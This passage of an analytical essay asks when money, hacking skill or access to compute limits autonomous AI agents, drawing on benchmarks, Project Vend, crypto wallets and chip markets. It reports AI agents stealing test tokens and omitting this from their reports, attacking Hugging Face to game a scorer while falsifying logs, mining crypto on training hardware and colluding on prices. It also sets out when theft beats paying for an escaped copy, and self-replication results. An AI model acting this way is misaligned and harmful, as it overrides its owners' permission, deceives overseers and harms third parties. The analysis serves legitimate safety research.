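The agents usually spent less than these maximums, because the Center for AI Safety set the newer caps high enough for most projects to finish. On these assumptions, Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $100 per attempt, including the five attempts in six that earned nothing. Opus 4.8 succeeds about half as often but would roughly break even even if it spent the maximum on every attempt, so the most capable agent isn't necessarily the most profitable. The averages also depend on a few expensive projects. If every job paid the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn $32 per attempt.

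An agent could earn more by choosing which jobs it takes. Scale AI reports that agents' early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Choosing short jobs wouldn't help much, however. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. For example, agents can create digital art quickly but still struggle to transcribe music.

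AI agents are also poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An agent that can't reliably recognise bad work will sometimes send it to a client and lose future business.

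In these tests, people gave the newer agents complete instructions and input files, a computer with over 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and up to 24 hours per project. The agents also got their whole budget in advance. Nobody paid them for the work, and they didn't have to find clients or negotiate, because the index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. Qu and colleagues mention the index among ways agents might earn revenue, but it measures what agents can produce and doesn't test whether anyone would hire them.

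This is one reason why Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI has since tried agents on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65 per cent against the organisation's criteria. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither those newer versions nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A customer may pay nothing for a job that is two-thirds right, so an agent's income can stay low while its scores improve.

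### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real customers and real money. In the first phase, the shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set prices and answered customers' messages. Willison's blog post, also called *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero.

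The shop lost money. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. It announced that it would end the discounts but brought them back within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

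People did all the physical work. Anthropic says Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius didn't know. Claudius once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer. As the phase went on, loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

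It wasn't independent, though. Claudius could find suppliers but couldn't pay them, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued it from awkward situations. After reports of shoplifting, for example, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, and that the wage was below California's minimum. Anthropic also doesn't say how much the models cost to run, so we can't tell from the shop's profits whether it met the break-even condition.

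A bigger budget would probably have done little for the original shop, because it had nowhere to put extra stock. According to the instructions Willison quotes, each slot in the machine held about ten items, and Claudius wasn't supposed to order much more than 30 of any product. The shop needed better decisions, more customers and somebody to fill the shelves. Money can pay for some of this. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines whose AI agents could ask the company's staff to order and restock goods for a fee.

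Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. In the second version, according to Epoch AI, each model runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The main score is the average balance over five runs. Futurism reported in early 2026 that models started with $500, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500.

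More recently, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because those models worked alone. These three could email one another and began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real companies can face heavy penalties for fixing prices, so a real business might not keep all the money it made this way.

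The simulations suggest that newer models can stay profitable over many decisions. But the customers and sales are imaginary, and the people who built the test supplied the machine, the market and the starting money. We also can't compare the profit for a simulated week with the $168 cost of running an agent for a real week, because a computer can simulate a week in much less time.

### Bank accounts and wallets

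An agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it. Ordinary money usually passes through banks, where governments can stop criminals from using it. American "know your customer" rules require financial institutions to identify their customers and use that information to block dangerous ones (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*). The law treats an AI as software that belongs to somebody, so it has no legal identity of its own. It can make purchases through a person's or company's account, a service several payment companies now offer, but the account holder or the bank can revoke that access.

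A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require such an identity. A network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of how much currency each address holds. Whoever has the secret key for an address can spend its balance, and the network doesn't check whether a person or a program is using the key. No bank has to approve the payment, and governments generally can't freeze the balance.

People can still control cryptocurrency where it meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges that convert it into dollars often have to identify their customers. Some companies hold customers' keys for them and can refuse to make a payment. Issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, can freeze funds. Marino and Juels observe that many of these controls have gaps. Still, if an agent's landlord or electricity company accepts only dollars, the agent may have to identify itself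 to get them, even if it has plenty of cryptocurrency.

Mistakes with a wallet can also be expensive, because nobody can reverse a payment. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had given it a false command. The break-even condition has no separate term for such losses, although a single one could exceed what an agent would earn from years of writing blog posts.

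Some agents with wallets have become rich on paper. Someone gave the chatbot Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, and after the chatbot promoted the coin, its holding rose to over $1 million. This shows that an agent can attract attention and benefit from speculation, but it's poor evidence that agents can earn a steady income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing such tokens, so a change in a platform's rules could end their income.

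### The Automaton experiment

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an experiment in which an agent has to fund its own operation from a cryptocurrency wallet. The French cryptocurrency site Cryptoast reported in *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* that Wen claimed to have created the first AI that pays for itself, improves itself and copies itself without human help. His software, Conway Terminal, is supposed to let agents act in the outside world without asking a person for permission. It uses x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge software directly in stablecoins.

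Wen argued that permission has replaced intelligence as the main bottleneck for AI, because the internet was built on the assumption that its users are human. If he's right, many agents are limited by a lack of trust, and more money would do little for them until sellers accept their payments. Systems like his could make money more important by giving agents more places to spend it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that putting more distance between people and AI was bad for the world. He also questioned how independent such an agent could be when companies like OpenAI and Anthropic operate the models it runs on. A company that supplies the model can stop serving the agent even if the agent has its own wallet and pays on time, which is another form of the weakness of Level 2.

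Cryptoast gives no figures for revenue, costs or survival times to support Wen's claims, and no audited accounts of the experiment appear to be public. The announcement is evidence that a developer built tools for an agent to make payments, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent can earn enough to keep making them. Two months later, Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents still didn't exist and that evidence of lasting economic independence was limited.

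A convincing audit would have to separate an agent's sales from gifts and from rises in the price of tokens. A blockchain's public record of payments would help, but it wouldn't necessarily show who the customers were, so an agent could appear to support itself when its developer was buying everything it sold. The audit would also have to include copies of the agent that ran out of money, because a single survivor might have been lucky.

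### What more money would buy

Low earnings make money scarce for an agent, but money is the binding constraint only if the agent could use more of it to get what it lacks. Suppose an agent earns $100 a week and costs $168 to run. A gift of $1,000 would cover its weekly loss of $68 for almost 15 weeks. If its goal is a long calculation that advances with every hour of running time, the gift brings it closer to that goal, so money is the binding constraint. If its goal requires a growing business, the gift may only cover its losses for those weeks without helping the business grow.

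A freelance agent that produces unacceptable work mainly lacks skill. Money can buy a little more skill, but an agent already using the best model on sale can't buy a better one. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a second agent as a critic improved the work and helped the first agent use a larger budget. Even so, Fable 5 failed on most projects when it could spend up to $150 on each.

A human-level AI would have this problem much less and should earn much more than today's agents, because by definition it could do most of what a skilled remote worker does. But it could also do much more with each extra dollar, since the workers it rented would be competent. Money could therefore limit it more than it limits today's agents, provided that hosts and sellers were willing to deal with it.

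## When can skill at breaking into systems replace money?

An AI that is good at breaking into systems can take some of what it needs without paying. If it does this well enough, a bigger budget is of little use to it, and the main threat to its plans is detection. Skill at paid software work, such as programming, raises an AI's income, but the AI still has to buy what it needs, so money can remain its main limit.

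An AI can steal only what it can reach through a computer, such as computing time, passwords, data and cryptocurrency, so it can't steal an electrician's labor or a planning official's signature. It could pay for these things with stolen money, but sellers would ask it the same questions they ask any other buyer. Intrusion therefore replaces money most directly when the AI is short of computing power. Even then, another shortage may become the main limit, as in the invented example earlier, where the AI had free compute but too few people or firms to trade with.

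### The cheapest way to get something

Thompson argues that an acquisitive AI will choose the cheapest means of getting resources, whatever its final goal, because waste leaves less for that goal. In his game of trade and theft, people always see a theft and only have to decide whether to respond. Real victims often don't notice. We can add this to the game by supposing that people notice and punish a theft with probability p. With Sₐ for the AI's payoff from unpunished theft, Eₐ for trade and −Pₐ for punished theft, stealing is better than buying on average when

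p < (Sₐ − Eₐ) ÷ (Sₐ + Pₐ)

The top of the fraction is what the AI saves by not paying. The bottom is how much better off the AI is if it gets away with the theft than if it gets caught.

Suppose a month on a server is worth $3,000 to an AI and costs $2,000 to rent. The table shows how high the chance of getting caught can be before theft stops being worthwhile. If the AI can't afford the rent, its alternative to stealing is to go without, so Eₐ is zero.

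| The AI's position | Loss if caught | Steals if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| Much to lose, can pay the rent | $17,000 | 10% |
| Much to lose, no cash | $17,000 | 15% |
| Little to lose, can pay the rent | $1,000 | 50% |
| Little to lose, no cash | $1,000 | 75% |

An AI with savings, customers and rented servers could lose them all if it were caught stealing a month of computing. A copy that has just escaped has none of these to lose, so it would accept much worse odds of success. A shortage of money can therefore make theft the best option.

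### A fee the agent couldn't pay

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model lacked the test tokens it needed for a task, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network where developers pay fees in these tokens. The model tried to get free tokens from services for developers but failed. It then checked 362 addresses whose keys were already public, found one with enough tokens and spent them without permission.

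*An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that needed test tokens to cover fees. More tokens would have let it finish the task honestly, but any beyond the fees would have been useless. In that narrow sense, money was its binding constraint. Dollars wouldn't necessarily have helped, since Dent notes that the tokens have no value outside testing. The simplest solution would have been to ask the user for a wallet with some tokens in it.

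Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's recorded reasoning. The agent considered whether using the tokens was ethical, then concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. Its final report didn't mention the spending. OpenAI concluded that a model can act on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the owner's permission. The incident is a reason to expect similar behaviour with real money, but it doesn't prove it, because the agent justified the spending partly on the grounds that the tokens were worthless. OpenAI redacted the amount stolen, and nobody has identified the owner, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

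### An attack for information

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lacked something that money couldn't buy. They were taking ExploitGym, an OpenAI-run test of hacking ability that tells each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack in July 2026.

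Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't let anyone in. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the proof without completing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject proof obtained this way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Nobody was selling this information, and the agents didn't need it to pass. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their proof. An accurate description of the scorer would have helped them more than money.

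OpenAI was already paying for the agents' computing power, but each agent had a limited budget. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agent that started the message board got around this by passing its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Extra running time was therefore useful to an individual agent, even if the group mainly lacked information.

The agents also took another customer's space on a commercial cloud service, which gave them easier access to the internet. An agent with a payment card and permission to go online could have bought the same service. Greenblatt lists shared infrastructure and login details among the agents' reasons for joining the attack, but the most common reason was learning about the scorer.

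The agents' access didn't get them what they wanted. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, but METR found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

### Turning stolen compute into money

Alibaba's ROME agent used computing power to make money. Its developers were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and the behaviour that earns rewards is strengthened. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, they found out early one morning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which means doing computation for a cryptocurrency's network in return for coins.

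The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured system. But the alarms returned during several training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The developers found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, which raised the developers' costs. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

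If ROME mined coins to spend them, it had spare compute and was short of money, which would make it the clearest case of the four for money as a constraint. However, the developers' account mentions no amount of coins, no recipient and no purchase. They call the behaviour an instrumental side effect, which suggests it served some purpose. But an agent might also start a mining program because its training data contained many examples of people doing so. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* is based on the same technical report, so it isn't independent evidence for either explanation.

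In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that people had designed to run at others' expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the agent looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet. It uses these models to plan further break-ins, while the owners pay for the computing. It is instructed to install mining software on victims' machines and may take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

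The agent needs time on a capable model. Its operators could buy that time, but a legitimate seller might cut them off on learning what they were doing. Stealing compute keeps them anonymous and prevents an AI company from banning their account, so a larger budget would only partly replace theft.

Symantec says the design could sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next" (quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*). It is unclear whether the design has ever worked, and the number of real victims is unknown. Symantec obtained the instructions through a decoy that imitated an unprotected model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools.

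There is computing power to steal. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that two security companies found 175,000 AI servers open to the public in 130 countries. Even if each had an H100 chip, which is very unlikely, together they would provide only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. They might be able to run a few thousand copies of an AI, but not the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's calculation.

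Infobae also describes an underground market that resold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at well below the normal price. Techzine reports that criminals earn revenue from stolen computing power. An AI that stole more compute than it needed could sell the rest and spend the money on other things, while an AI with little skill at intrusion could buy stolen compute cheaply.

An attacker can break into a system and still fail to make money from it for basic reasons. In an extortion operation called JadePuffer, a person chose the victim and set up the attack, and an AI model did most of the rest, including encrypting a database and writing a ransom note. But ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that the note's Bitcoin address appears to be a common example from online explanations. The attacker might never have received a payment, and the victim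 couldn't have recovered the data by paying.

### Were these agents seeking power?

OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a byproduct of its models' attempts to solve the test. On this view, the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, not seeking power. The wallet case fits this view well, because the agent took tokens to pay the fees and finished its task, whereas a power-seeking system would have had a reason to keep looking for more wallets. Symantec's case is even weaker evidence of power-seeking, because people gave the agent its aims.

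Critics disagree about who or what was at fault. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* blames the companies for giving agents hacking tools and letting them run for days without monitoring. OpenAI's technical report suggests a slightly different failure, since a monitoring tool raised an alarm about earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. Transformer calls the attack misalignment and loss of control because OpenAI didn't want it and the agents did it anyway to achieve their goal. Haggstrom, responding in *Going rogue* to an article that denied the models had gone rogue, regards the incident as the clearest warning so far.

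Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, also called it a major warning in a post for Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied with a possibly simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do that.

Most of what the agents did seems to have been an attempt to finish their tasks, but that doesn't make it harmless. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents. ROME's behaviour is harder to explain this way, since mining coins didn't help with its tasks. Still, none of these incidents shows an AI building up resources for a purpose of its own.

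The agents' motives affect whether theft can replace money mainly because an agent with a specific task needs resources only until the task ends. The wallet agent needed to steal only once. An AI that wanted resources for almost any goal would need lasting access, which is much harder to steal.

### Why stolen access runs out

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gained and lost control of another system. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same test took over an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and the crash set off an alarm the next day. OpenAI then took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

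| What the agents took | How long before discovery or loss of access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test tokens | 91 days | An audit found the spending long after the task was over |
| Control of OpenAI's software service | 1 day to the first alarm, 9 days to shutdown | OpenAI took the service offline |
| Access to Hugging Face's servers | About 2 days | Hugging Face cut it off |
| ROME's training hardware | Not stated | Firewall alarms led the developers to the agent's logs |

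These few cases suggest that small thefts are the easiest to hide. A fee in worthless tokens inconveniences nobody, but heavy use of someone else's computers can slow them down, raise the owner's bills or crash them. An AI could therefore use theft to replace a small amount of money much more easily than a large, steady income.

The risk also adds up over time. Suppose investigators have a 5 per cent chance of finding each stolen server each month, and finding one leads them to the rest. An AI with one stolen server has a 54 per cent chance of keeping it for a year. With ten, its chance of avoiding discovery is 60 per cent for one month but 0.2 per cent for a year.

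An AI could keep its break-ins separate so that one discovery didn't expose the others, but it would still gradually lose servers. The security company Darktrace analysed a campaign that had infected 141 servers and found only 45 still online. It thought some owners had probably discovered and removed the infection. An AI would have to keep breaking into new servers to replace the ones it lost.

Repairs make break-ins harder, though a skilled AI may find another way in. OpenAI reported the flaw in its software service to the developer on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. By 9 July, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. JadePuffer's model once recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds. But its attack relied on older, known flaws, which owners can remove by updating their software. Owners could secure many of the open AI servers by setting a password.

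Investigators can also trace a theft to the AI responsible. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to prevent this by falsifying records of their actions, and METR found false outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. The cases it found were small tests, and it could still reconstruct most of the attack. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in AI computing credits over six days. By Thompson's reasoning, a victim who has lost a few hundred dollars' worth of computing time won't pay for such an investigation, so an AI might get away with many small thefts from different people.

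A serious theft can also lead to tighter controls on other AIs. After these incidents, OpenAI restricted its models' internet access during similar tests and expanded monitoring to all their activity. This makes even models that weren't involved more likely to be caught.

Breaking into systems also takes time that an AI could spend on paid work. Suppose it can keep a stolen server for ten days, and that renting the same computing power costs $3.60 an hour, or $864 for the ten days. A copy that earns $50 an hour would earn that in about 17 hours. If breaking in takes longer, renting is the better choice even with no risk of getting caught. At $5 an hour, earning the rent would take about 173 hours, so theft would be much more attractive. Today's agents, which fail at most freelance jobs but can already break into real companies, are closer to the $5 case.

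## When is access to computing power the limit, even for a rich AI?

An AI needs computing power to run copies of itself, and far more to train a better version. Each copy needs only a few chips, and different copies can run in different buildings, so the AI can rent more machines as its income grows. But training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips or more that have to work together for weeks or months.

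Specialist companies rent out small numbers of chips by the hour, so money can be the limit for an AI that only wants to run more copies of itself. The largest clusters take years to build, and AI companies usually reserve them before they open. An AI that wants to train a better model might therefore have enough money and still be unable to rent enough chips.

The world's capacity for running agents is also growing faster than its raw computing speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Epoch AI's comparison of all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, but their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Agents often need to keep a long record of their work available, so they benefit from the newer chips' memory and connections as well as their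 speed. These figures are calculated, and in a test with one model, one of the newest chips produced only about half the predicted output.

### What $1 million a month can rent

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but researchers still use it as a unit of computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two rental prices for mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. A month has about 730 hours, so at the lower price a budget of $1 million a month would keep this many running:

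$1,000,000 ÷ ($2.74 × 730) ≈ 500 H100s

At the median advertised rate, the budget would keep 388 running. The rental company Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, the budget would keep 304 running.

The largest clusters are thousands of times bigger. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is second, with 818,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. About one in five of these power estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

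Five hundred H100s would be useful for running copies of an AI. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and we assume it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, the 500 chips could run about 2,000 copies. Each copy would cost about 70 cents an hour, compared with $3.60 at the 2021 price.

Five hundred is a tiny number for training. On the same assumptions, a training run the size of Grok 4's (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would cost about $950 million. The table shows how long it would take with different budgets.

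| Monthly budget | H100s it rents | Share of Colossus 2 | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 79 years |
| $10 million | 5,000 | 0.5% | 8 years |
| $100 million | 50,000 | 5% | 10 months |
| $1 billion | 500,000 | 45% | 29 days |

An AI in the first or second row is still short of money, even if its whole plan depends on training a better model. Ten times the budget would cut its wait by nine-tenths. But the table uses the same price, $2.74, however many chips the AI rents, which is reasonable for a few hundred chips but very unlikely to hold for half a million.

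### Where the chips run out

The five largest sites on Kiplinger's list each have more computing power than 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI names the users of three of them, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. Google DeepMind owns a fourth. A new customer with $1 billion a month would have to either persuade one of these companies to give up space or wait for somebody to build more.

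Building new data centers takes years. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as having no computing power in December 2024, and expects it to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips at the start of 2028. Kiplinger reports that two of OpenAI's planned sites will each cost about $60 billion. An AI with that much money could pay for a similar site but couldn't use it this year.

Some customers do rent very large amounts of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* mentions a deal in which the Chinese company Tencent leases 100,000 GPUs from Oracle. Such leases are long-term agreements between well-known companies, and an AI might not get one even if it had the money.

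The market for small amounts of computing power is becoming more like the market for oil or electricity. S&P Global Energy announced daily US prices for four Nvidia chips in late 2026. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes brokers that find spare capacity for start-ups competing with much larger companies for it. Two investors told Newcomer they had turned down deals with such brokers because the shortage might not last.

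For now, the shortage is pushing up prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a finding by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that between January and late October, the rent for an H100 rose 35 per cent and the rent for the newer H200 rose 160 per cent. (The firm has invested in Ornn, the broker that supplied the data.) A fixed budget therefore rented only 38 per cent as many H200s as in January. Although chips are scarce, a customer who pays more can still get them, so each customer experiences the shortage as a lack of money.

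Sometimes paying more doesn't secure computing power. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, a Chinese market report from September, describes a customer who wanted H100 servers for three months. The customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each server, 18 per cent above the top of the usual range, and found none. This is only one case, and the short contract may have been part of the problem, since the same report lists four servers on offer for a full year at 87,000 yuan a month.

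### Memory and electricity

GPUs also need other scarce parts, such as memory. Nebius raised its GPU prices by 17 to 21 per cent in October and its price for ordinary server memory by 41 per cent, which suggests that memory was even harder to get. SMM reports that a seller in Shenzhen was asking $3,170 for one 64-gigabyte Samsung memory module. An AI could pay these prices for a few servers, but to equip a new data centre it would have to compete with every other builder for the same factories' output.

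Electricity is harder to buy quickly. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* summarises the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which tracks 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach 50 when the sites are complete. The agency considers the grid a serious bottleneck. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, and new transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some companies have put gas turbines or jet engines beside their data centres instead, but turbine blades are also in short supply.

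Neighbours can cause delays too. Opponents of the Stratos data centre in Utah, which could eventually use more electricity than the rest of the state, have delayed its start with protests and lawsuits. Money has some use here, since the project's backers have responded with a publicity campaign, but it hasn't prevented the delay.

### What suppliers and governments check

Since 19 November 2026, US export controls have covered remote access to advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing power didn't count as an export, because the seller didn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant exception to that advice. It also points out that BIS had supported a bill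 to give it this kind of authority, apparently because BIS thought it needed new legislation. Someone may therefore challenge the rule in court.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

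"Large" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which would cost $1.5 million a month to rent at October prices. This threshold is very low compared with Colossus 2. Governments have begun to pay attention to customers far too small to train a leading model.

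Suppliers also have to learn more about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data centre's identity checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers need a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for restricted customers.

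These rules target companies from particular countries, not AI systems. But an AI without a legal owner would have no good answer if asked who owned it, and it would be more likely to be asked the more computing power it wanted.

Chinese AI companies provide the best evidence on rich buyers with few willing sellers. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, though Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. Chinese companies have also ordered over 6 million of a chip Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. Nvidia could reportedly make about 3 million of them in 2027, so at least half of these orders would have to wait.

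Money still helps these companies get chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, recently sold for $2.8 million in China, where a budget would therefore buy about a fifth as much. Restrictions can thus make money more important to buyers, unless they have no way to get chips at any price.

### More copies of the same model

An AI that can't rent enough machines might try to copy itself onto somebody else's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on some self-replication tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests used simplified settings, and AISI cautioned that the results didn't show that models could replicate in the real world.

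In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process at once. They told AI agents to break into a test server and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the attempts that it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models improved from zero to 33 per cent over a similar period.

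Each test server had one easy flaw and no other defences. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it copied a smaller, publicly available model. That model ran on two H100s, and the experimenters had made sure the servers had suitable chips. A real agent would have to find such machines and keep their owners from noticing the extra load.

Even if an AI could reliably copy itself, it would only gain compute for running copies, not for training. The copies would be no more capable than the original, and machines scattered around the world would be poor substitutes for a cluster, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. Self-replication could make money less important to an AI that needs more workers, but it wouldn't much help one that needs a better model.

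### Is a shortage of compute really a shortage of money?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents need resources such as money, energy and especially compute to achieve long-term goals, whatever the goals are. An AI can't even run without compute. The paper uses this "resource constraint thesis" as part of its case for corporations that people would own and AIs would run, which are meant to let the law hold particular AIs responsible for what they do. Because the AIs in charge of a corporation would need its resources, they would look after them, and badly run corporations would eventually run out of money and compute.

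This shows that compute is necessary, but a necessary input isn't always the binding one. An AI can usually buy compute, so a shortage of compute is often just a shortage of money. Let M be the AI's monthly budget, p the monthly rent for one GPU, and Q the number of GPUs that sellers are willing and able to rent to it:

GPUs in use = the smaller of (M ÷ p) and Q

Suppose an H100 rents for $2,000 a month and sellers will rent the AI no more than 2,000 of them. Renting all 2,000 for a month would cost $4 million. With $1 million, the AI can rent only 500, so money is the limit. With $10 million, it can rent all 2,000 and has $6 million left that it can't spend on compute, so access is the limit. In general, access is the limit only when the AI has more money than it would cost to rent every chip available to it (M > p × Q). In an open market this rarely happens to a small customer, because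 it can outbid another customer for a few more chips.

However, compute differs from money in a way that supports Arbel and colleagues. An AI that runs out of money can keep working until its rent is due, and might earn enough to pay it. If it loses all its compute, it can't do anything, even with $1 million in a wallet, unless a person or another AI acts for it. It also can't save unused chip hours for later. So an AI has good reason to protect its supply of compute more carefully than its savings. But once that supply is secure, the main limit on growth for most customers is still money.

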